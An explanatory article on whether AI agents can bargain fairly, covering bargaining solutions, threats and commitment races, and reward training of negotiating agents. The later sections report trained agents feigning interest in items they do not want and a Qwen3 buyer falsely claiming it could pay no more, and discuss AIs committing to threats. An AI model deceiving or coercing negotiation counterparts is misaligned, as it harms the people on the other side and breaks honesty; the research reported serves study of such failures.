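# Can AI agents be trained to bargain fairly and avoid destructive threats?

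## What counts as a fair deal, and what counts as bargaining failure?

AI agents that act for different people or organisations may bargain when both could gain by agreeing but they want different agreements. Such bargaining is studied in artificial intelligence and in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers ask whether training can lead the agents to deals that both sides have reason to accept. They also ask how to limit the damage when the agents reach no deal, or when one threatens harm to get its way.

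Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts at scale, though they are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Agents that haggle for consumers may follow. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that the AI company Anthropic was consulting law firms to learn how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Defending a client this way requires some idea of how much each side should get, which economists have debated since 1950.

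### Basic terms

A principal is the person or organisation an agent works for. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, averaged over the possible results when chance is involved. Most of the small agents in this research learn their policies by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought more reward. In self-play, an agent trains with a copy or an earlier version of itself.

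An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. It is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. An outcome can have either property without the other, as the best-known game in the field shows.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

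| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Arms races have the same structure when each state would like both to disarm but fears disarming alone.

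The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of a family of games called social dilemmas. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Clifton counts a symmetric two-player game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and the players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have both motives.

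Getting players to cooperate in such a game can be hard, but nobody disputes which outcome counts as cooperation, because only one cell of the payoff table is better for both players than mutual defection.

### When several good agreements compete

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. The usual example is Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice.

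In a symmetric game, a fair deal is easy to identify. Suppose two players get payoffs of 3 and 2 if they both go to the Bach concert, and 2 and 3 if they both go to the Stravinsky concert. They can choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. No other arrangement gives a higher total or a more equal split.

Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version to remove that way out. Here the Bach lover's payoff comes first:

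| | Stravinsky lover plays B | Stravinsky lover plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach lover plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players would rather attend either concert together than end up apart. Neither can gain from a mismatch, so the temptation to defect that drives the Prisoner's Dilemma is absent. A mismatch is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome worse for every party than some agreement they could have made. The players still have to choose which agreement to make, and a coin toss no longer gives them equal payoffs.

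One way to choose is to adopt a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together. Four welfare functions are standard. In what follows, u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of the Bach lover and the Stravinsky lover. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂, and the pair (d₁, d₂) is called the disagreement point, which here is (0, 0).

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs, which is 5 if both play B and 4 if both play S, so it favours B. The egalitarian rule maximises the gain of whoever gains less, which is 1 under B and 2 under S, so it favours S.

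*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. Going to either concert for certain gives a product of 4. If the pair goes to hear Bach with probability p and Stravinsky otherwise, the Bach lover expects 2 + 2p and the Stravinsky lover expects 2 − p. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², peaks at 4.5 when p = ½. Nash's rule therefore selects a fair coin toss, worth 3 to the Bach lover and 1.5 to the Stravinsky lover.

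Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered an alternative that compares each person's gain with the most that person could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. In this game, those maximums are 4 and 2. The coin toss gives each person three quarters of their maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule recommends it too.

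| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Choice in this game | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | Both play B | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ | Both play S | 2, 2 |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

The coin toss lies halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices, but only because of the numbers in this example. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that Nash's rule is a compromise between the two that generally leans utilitarian.

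### The disagreement point

Three of the four formulas depend on what happens if talks collapse. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any party can cause disagreement alone, because an agreement needs everyone's consent. A good fallback therefore strengthens a party's claim.

Suppose the Bach lover has another invitation for the evening, worth 1. Nash's rule now selects Bach with probability ¾, giving the Bach lover an expected payoff of 3.5 and the other person 1.25. The egalitarian rule, which previously selected Stravinsky every time, now selects Bach with probability ⅓. The utilitarian choice does not change, because the sum of payoffs does not depend on the disagreement point.

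Damaging the other side's fallback works just as well. If a mismatch left the Stravinsky lover with −1 instead of 0, Nash's rule would select Bach every time. This gives a bargainer a reason to make threats. Nash excluded threats from the 1950 model by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent.

Even without threats, the disagreement point is not obvious. Stastny and colleagues use the payoffs of a mismatch. The Queen Mary University of London lecture notes *Bargaining* use the payoff each player can guarantee whatever the other does. The Bach lover can guarantee an average of 4/3, and the Stravinsky lover 2/3, by randomising in the right proportions. With those numbers Nash's recommendation does not change, but the egalitarian one becomes a lottery in which the pair hears Bach two times in nine. So two people who agree on the egalitarian principle could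 still disagree about the deal if they use different disagreement points.

### What the axioms assume

A product of gains is not an intuitive measure of fairness. Nash arrived at it indirectly, by listing conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable solution should satisfy, and then proving that only one rule satisfies them all. In the modern statement that Kıbrıs gives, there are four:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle for an agreement when another would be better for one and no worse for the other.
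- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it stays the choice.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is worth (1, 1). No agreement's payoffs can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that agreement and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of agreements therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose payoffs never add up to more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible answer. The independence axiom implies that (1, 1) is also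 the answer in the original set.

Scale invariance largely determines the solution to the concert game. Under this axiom, we can double the Stravinsky lover's payoffs without changing anything of substance, which makes the two concerts worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). The game is then symmetric, and a coin toss is the obvious solution. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both satisfy the first three axioms, so they agree here. The original game is asymmetric only if a payoff of 2 to one person can be compared with a payoff of 2 to the other, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules both need such comparisons.

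This is a practical difficulty for AI agents because developers choose the numbers used as rewards, and two firms have no particular reason to choose the same units.

The independence axiom has attracted the most criticism. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash expressed misgivings about it in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the options removed may have favoured one party, in which case the choice should shift. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same.

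That guarantee is narrower than it may sound. Add a third concert to the game, worth 0 to the Bach lover and 4 to the Stravinsky lover. Nothing has become worse for anyone, yet under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the Bach lover's payoff falls from 3 to about 2.3, because the Stravinsky lover can now hope for more. Under Nash's rule it falls to about 2.7. The egalitarian rule raises both people from 2 to about 2.3, and Kıbrıs shows that it never makes anyone lose from an expansion of this kind. (A table in Stastny and colleagues credits the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with the same property, which the example contradicts.)

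### Equal shares, equal gains, equal treatment

People may mean different things when they call a deal fair. Kıbrıs gives an example in which these meanings lead to different deals. The European Union and a candidate country are negotiating the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union while preparing to join. If they fail to agree, the candidate stays out and both get a payoff of 0. If they agree, the candidate's payoff is t and the Union's is 2(1 − t), so any change in the tariff affects the Union's payoff twice as much as the candidate's.

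The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select a tariff of ½, which divides the range equally and gives the Union a gain of 1 and the candidate a gain of ½. The egalitarian rule selects a tariff of ⅔, at which both gain ⅔ but the candidate gets two thirds of the disputed range. The utilitarian rule sets the tariff at 0, because any increase reduces the Union's gain by more than it raises the candidate's, and this leaves the candidate no better off than if it had walked away.

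All of these rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the parties' names would swap their payoffs. Impartiality is a weak requirement, since here it allows one party to take the entire gain. Every tariff in the example is also Pareto-optimal, provided the candidate joins, so requiring efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine how the gain is divided.

The two requirements together do exclude some deals. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with two efficient equilibria, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). Preferring the second would be hard to defend because the total is lower, the gap is wider and the worse-off player gets less. An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) equal to its mirror image (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1). No such argument works against B, S or the coin toss in the concert game.

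Nash's solution also may not be about fairness at all. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but was trying to work out what two highly rational people, each fully informed of the other's preferences, should expect to get. The symmetry axiom represented equal bargaining skill. Some of the solution's results seem to reflect bargaining power more than justice. In another version of the tariff example, the two sides initially have equally strong preferences, and Nash's rule sets the tariff at ½. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, the tariff drops to ⅓. The more risk-averse side does worse, so it has an incentive to hide its risk aversion. Kıbrıs shows that when the parties report their own preferences to someone applying Nash's rule, each does best by pretending to mind risk as little as possible.

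### Agents trained apart

Most of this theory is decades old, but AI researchers took it up fairly recently. In January 2020, Clifton, of the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, published an agenda on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between advanced AI systems. Clifton argued that losses from failed bargaining may grow with the capabilities of the parties, and that AI systems may differ from humans in how well they can commit to a course of action, modify themselves and predict one another.

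In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues) gave the wider field its name and a research programme. It observed that AI's famous successes in chess, Go and two-player poker came in games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and there is nothing to agree on. Such games are a small minority even among the simplest ones. Two players with two actions each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet by a rough keyword count, 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

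Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the new field from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between an agent and the principal above it, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because two agents may each serve their principals faithfully and still fail to reach a deal.

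The concert game shows how this can happen when different firms train the agents. Suppose one firm considers the utilitarian rule fair and trains its agent to play B, while the other prefers the egalitarian rule and trains its agent to play S. The agents first meet after deployment, and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that the agents follow different reasonable principles for choosing among agreements. It can happen even when neither agent is greedy. If the Bach lover's agent plays S out of concern for equality and the Stravinsky lover's agent plays B because the total is higher, each is following the principle that favours the other side, yet both still get 0. Neither firm would discover the problem through self-play, because an agent's copy always shares its principle.

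## Why do threats get made, and why are some carried out?

People, companies and states also make threats to get a better deal, and sometimes they carry them out, even though a one-off threat between rational parties looks empty. A party makes a threat when it announces that it will harm another, at some loss to itself, unless the other meets a demand. If the other party refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and comes too late to change the refusal. A rational victim who foresees this has no reason to give in.

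Suppose that a threatener demands 30 from a victim, and could inflict a loss of 100 at a cost to itself of 10.

| What happens | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | 30 | −30 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, no punishment | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, punishment | −10 | −100 |

In one Nash equilibrium of this game, the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the victim pays. Refusing would increase the victim's loss from 30 to 100. The threatener loses nothing by planning to punish, because the victim never refuses.

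Game theorists use a stricter standard, subgame perfection, to rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. It requires the players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach. After a refusal, the threatener gets 0 by doing nothing and −10 by punishing, so a plan to punish does not meet this standard. The victim can work this out in advance and refuse.

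### What makes a threat credible

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. For instance, a threatener can bind itself irreversibly, or put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down. In the example, any forfeit above 10 makes punishing a refusal better for the threatener than backing down. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic study of how bargainers gain by limiting their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. Such a restriction is a credible commitment if others have good reason to believe it will hold.

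Ellsberg's other two methods influence what the victim believes. The threatener can leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or can appear irrational. (Ellsberg noted that Hitler succeeded by actually being irrational.) The victim's doubt need not be large, because a victim who thinks punishment has probability q expects to lose 100q by refusing, so paying 30 is better whenever q is above 0.3.

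Reputation can have the same effect. A threatener who expects to meet many victims may accept losing 10 today to collect 30 from each of the others later. Even in one-off encounters, people often punish at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the second person will accept any positive amount, but people typically reject splits they consider unfair.

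This explains why a victim might give in, but not yet why threats fail. A rational victim who fully understands a credible threat will give in, so the threatener will have nothing to punish.

### How threats change the split

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's 1950 bargaining model to include threats. Each party first chooses a threat that it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains over that point by Nash's rule. They always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat, but the threats still affect who gets what.

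The arithmetic is simple if the parties can pay each other. Let s be the largest total they can achieve together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gains from agreeing, so the first party gets

d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the gap between d₁ and d₂ matters, so a party can gain by threatening something that would hurt both sides if it would hurt the other side more. The threat in the earlier example would cost the threatener 10 and the victim 100, a gap of 90. Nash's model predicts that the victim will pay 45, which is more than the 30 demanded.

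Threat power can be hard to see in a payoff table. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The best total is 3, and the solution gives 2 to the row player and 1 to the column player. The gap is 1 because the row player can threaten to play Top, which would put it 1 ahead in either column. Without threats, the game would suggest an even split of 1.5 each, since each player can guarantee an average of 0 whatever the other does.

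Kohlberg and Neyman extend the model to larger groups. In one example, many people can produce something only if an official approves, and the official's power to refuse is worth 25% of the output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are worth 42% in total, but if approval from either one is enough, the total is only 8.5%. If an official who refuses without a valid reason expects a penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output would cut the single official's 25% to about 6%.

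### Why rational parties fail to agree

Wars raise the same puzzle as punishments, because both sides would be better off accepting the eventual result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two parties who can divide $100 if they agree. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 to fighting. More generally, suppose the first party would win with probability p, and fighting costs the parties c₁ and c₂, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any deal that gives the first party a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

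This range can disappear if the parties disagree about who would win. If both are certain they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must come from private information. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe the other.

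Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that clever negotiation rules cannot always solve this problem. Consider a seller with one item and a possible buyer. Each knows only their own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and they come from overlapping continuous ranges, so neither party can be sure that a sale makes sense. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem states that no procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of these conditions:

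- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party, knowing their own valuation, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

The loss can be substantial. If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best possible procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least ¼ higher than the seller's. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fall through, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gains.

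Di Giovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that theories of bargaining between AI agents that can inspect each other have mostly assumed that this problem does not arise. The theorem would not apply if the agents could prove their valuations to each other.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a party may be unable to commit to a deal. A rising state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but if nothing will hold it to that promise, a declining rival may prefer to attack now. Fearon also considered disputes over things the parties cannot divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006) argued that these are commitment problems too. As Clifton explains, two countries that agree on the odds of winning a territory could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war, but they need some assurance that the loser will accept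 the result.

Even when parties have perfect information and can make binding promises, one cause of bargaining failure remains. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, call it miscoordination, which happens when the parties aim for different reasonable equilibria. They argue that technology for conditional commitments and conditional disclosure could help agents overcome the other causes, but is not enough to solve this one.

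### Two demands for 60

Suppose two agents must divide 100, and each commits to demanding either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. They get nothing if both demand 60, and split the money evenly if both demand 40.

| | Other demands 60 | Other demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Demand 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent demands 60 and the other demands 40. Both are efficient, but the agents disagree about which is better, and the rules don't favour either equilibrium.

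There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent demands 60 with the same probability p. An agent that demands 60 expects 60(1 − p), and one that demands 40 expects 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p. An agent will randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 0.2. The agents then clash 4% of the time and expect 48 each, compared with 50 each if both demanded 40.

Clashes happen less often when the outcome is worse for both agents. If each agent lost 100 in a clash instead of getting 0, the probability that an agent demands 60 would fall to 1 in 15. Clashes would then happen less than half a percent of the time, and each agent's expected payoff would rise to 49.3.

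These reassuring numbers depend on each agent knowing how likely the other is to demand 60. In the original table, if each agent believes this probability is only 10%, each expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong, since each agent is in fact certain to demand 60.

### Commitment races

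If one agent could lock in a demand for 60 and show it to the other in time, the other's best reply would be to take 40. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

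The danger of incompatible commitments grows with the time it takes each side to see what the other has committed to. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both may have locked in the demand.

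Kokotajlo worries about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and will give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. They would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing, but each can gain by committing early, when it knows less.

Agents can end up in this position even if they only mean to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the concert game with three concerts, for example, the Nash solution gives the Bach lover about 2.7 and the Stravinsky lover 2, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both about 2.3. If the Bach lover's agent insists on the Nash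 share and the Stravinsky lover's agent insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, no deal satisfies both. If the agents swapped rules, both demands could be met with something left over.

Transparency can make dangerous commitments easier to head off, but it can also make them more tempting. Clifton notes that a country that monitors its rival closely may notice preparations for such a commitment in time to respond. But a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

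### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how such commitments might work between two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to information about the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

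In the model, T is the time when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, each agent can commit to constraints on its future program, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The agents can commit at different times and in stages. After T, the programs report their demands. They divide the resource if the demands are compatible and follow their fallback plans if not.

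Bob could try to use this flexibility to avoid a conflict by reading Alice's program before choosing his own, but a follow-up, DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why he might not. Alice knows that someone who looks first probably intends to adapt, so she has a reason to make her program demand more if Bob has looked. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking, risking a conflict for the chance of a better deal. He faces the same problem if his program starts with a high demand and lowers it when it detects a clash, since Alice can make her program demand more from such programs.

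DiGiovanni therefore drops the usual assumption that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. To reach one, agents normally have to predict each other's actions accurately, and here they have an incentive to avoid learning the information they would need to do that. DiGiovanni instead proposes studying what each agent might plausibly believe about the other and what it would do given those beliefs.

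The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents interact, so it does not represent reputation. It also leaves out the choices of the people who develop the agents.

### Would capable agents avoid such clashes?

Many people doubt that very intelligent agents would destroy value in this way. Both sides know that conflict would hurt them, and each could try to predict the other from past behaviour or by asking what it would do in the other's place. Agents that reason alike might even expect their choices to match, so one agent's choice to make a fair demand would be evidence that the other will do the same. Fair demands are also safer, because more counterparts will accept them.

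DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, agrees that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but argues that this is not guaranteed. A choice can be the best one given what an agent knows at the time and still turn out badly. Two agents can follow the same theory of rational choice but differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice. Past behaviour may be a poor guide if the stakes were lower then or if the other agent has since changed its mind about how others reason.

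*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could escape the other side's influence by not simulating that side before committing. Within days, the author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" and limited the claim to cases where the two sides' demands overlap only slightly.

Kokotajlo considers a different objection, that costly fights are rare in human society. One reply is that an AI may be able to make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, which a person cannot do. Another is that people do fight when no authority governs them. These arguments show how capable agents could clash, but not how often they would. That depends largely on how similarly the agents reason about each other before they can communicate.

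### Refusing every threat

An agent could try to stop threats by committing never to give in. In the example at the start of this section, a threatener who knows about that policy gains nothing from making the threat and loses 10 if it carries the threat out. The policy deters anyone who learns of it in time and responds sensibly.

A victim's refusal does not deter a threatener who has already committed. Suppose the threatener must commit before learning whether a particular victim will refuse, and expects a fraction r of victims to do so. If the threatener gains 30 from each victim who gives in and loses 10 on each who refuses, making threats is profitable on average whenever r is below 0.75. Even if seven in ten victims always refuse, the threatener still profits on average by making threats and carrying them out against those seven.

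Whether a victim does better by refusing depends on how many threats refusal prevents. Suppose that a victim loses 30 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat is carried out. Suppose also that everyone threatens an agent known to give in, while only a fraction f, who commit to threats without checking how the target will respond, threaten an agent known to refuse. The first agent loses 30 per encounter and the second loses 100f on average. Refusing is better only if f is below 0.3, meaning that it prevents more than 70% of the threats.

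A gentler version rejects unfair demands only some of the time, and does so more often when the demand is more unfair. Suppose an agent considers 50 out of 100 fair and meets a demand for 60. If it accepts with a probability just under five sixths, the other side gets slightly less than 50 on average and would have done better by asking for 50. The policy also limits the damage when two agents have slightly different ideas of fairness. If one sincerely thinks it deserves 55 and asks for that, the deal fails about 9% of the time instead of always.

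DiGiovanni objects that the other side may not choose its demand in response to this policy. An agent that commits to a fair demand without looking at its counterpart's choice, because it fears exploitation, should not feel sure that the counterpart will look first. In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, a reader suggested that smart agents would solve the problem with a policy of this kind. The reply was similarly that a counterpart might have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. Against a counterpart that has already committed to demanding 60, the gentler policy yields about 33 on average, while accepting would yield 40.

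### Telling a threat from a hard offer

An agent that refuses threats but still wants to trade has to tell threats from trade offers. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that ordinary bargaining is full of mild threats, since every offer implies that the bargainer may walk away. It defines extortion as a threat that leaves a victim who resists worse off than if the other party had done nothing. This definition depends on a baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat.

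The payoffs after the threat do not show what the baseline was. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that paying someone not to carry out a threat has the same payoff structure as dividing the gains from a trade, because both sides prefer the payment to the worst outcome. Nesov adds in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* that the baseline is also hard to identify because, by the time the victim has to decide, it did not happen.

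Whether a demand for 60 out of 100 is a threat depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that both agents leave with nothing, the demand is a hard offer that still leaves the other agent 40 better off. If the baseline is an even split, it threatens the other agent with losing 50 unless that agent gives up 10. An agent that refuses all threats would accept the demand in the first case and reject it in the second.

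In real disputes, each side tends to favour a baseline that suits it. In the Cuban missile crisis, an example given in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the Americans took it for granted that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In another example, managers want to cut pay. The union's baseline is the company's long-standing policy of decent wages, and the managers' is a profitable company. If both sides used agents that never give in to threats, the union's agent could treat the pay cut as a threat and the company's agent could treat a strike warning as one. Both would refuse, and the strike would go ahead.

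## What does training for reward do to agents that bargain?

How an agent learns to bargain depends on what its developers reward. In the simplest scheme, the agent's reward is its own profit if a deal closes and zero if talks fail. This is called naive training when the agent also treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

An agent rewarded only for its own share can learn to make hard demands even though they cause some deals to fail. Suppose it divides 100 with a partner who always accepts an even split and accepts 40 nine times in ten. Demanding 60 earns the agent 54 on average, compared with 50 for the even split, so training favours the higher demand. The partner's average falls from 50 to 36, but that loss doesn't affect the agent's reward.

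Misleading claims can raise the reward in the same way. If saying "I can't go above $30" makes a seller more likely to accept $30, training makes the agent more likely to say it, whether or not it is true. A lie lowers the reward only if it has bad consequences for the agent during training, for instance because the seller checks the claim and walks away.

What an agent learns also depends on its training partner. If the partner accepts 40 only seven times in ten, demanding 60 earns 42 on average, and the even split is better. An agent trained with a soft partner may therefore demand too much from a firmer one.

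### Deal or No Deal

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, an early experiment at Facebook AI Research. They trained small neural networks to negotiate in English over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree.

The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, and compromised too readily. One network then practised against a fixed imitator, using its own score as the reward. The strongest version also planned ahead, simulating how the conversation might continue after each message it could send. Against the imitator, this version scored 8.3 to 4.2 and closed 94% of deals. It did much worse with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine:

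| Agent | Agent's average score | Human's average score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reward training and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The hard bargaining left the agent no better off and lowered its human partners' scores by more than a quarter. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and many people chose to get nothing rather than give in. Of the deals it did close, 82% were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66% for the imitator.

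Lewis and colleagues also found that the agents pretended to want items they didn't need. In one conversation, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each and four books at nothing. It asked for all the hats and books, then gave up the books as if making a concession and got both hats, for all 10 of its possible points.

### Language models trained for profit

Modern language models can learn similar habits. In April 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B to buy products from a fixed seller that could not sell below its cost (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The buyer's reward for a deal was (B − P)/|B − C|, where B was its budget, P the final price and C the seller's cost. The buyer got 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget.

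The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers. Sellers began to walk away, and the buyer raised its offers for a while. It lowered them again once it had learned to keep sellers talking. By the end it closed 92% of deals and kept 84% of the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. GPT-5.4, without this training, closed as many deals but kept only 44%. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals, while GPT-5.4 as buyer closed 91%.

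In one negotiation, the model played a buyer with a budget of $56. Before training, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and settled at $30, telling the seller "I can go no higher". Liu and colleagues present this as persuasion, but the claim was false because the buyer could have paid $26 more.

A reward based on a fair deal can still encourage an agent to take more than its fair share. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act for one side in six kinds of negotiation. After training, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3%. In three of the six, the reward used a fair and efficient deal as a reference point, but it kept rising as the agent took more than that deal would give it. For example, if the fair deal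 gives the agent 60% of its maximum score, taking 60% earns a reward of 0.54, and taking 80% earns 0.82.

Training for profit does not always make agents tougher. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in two stages. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of that share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

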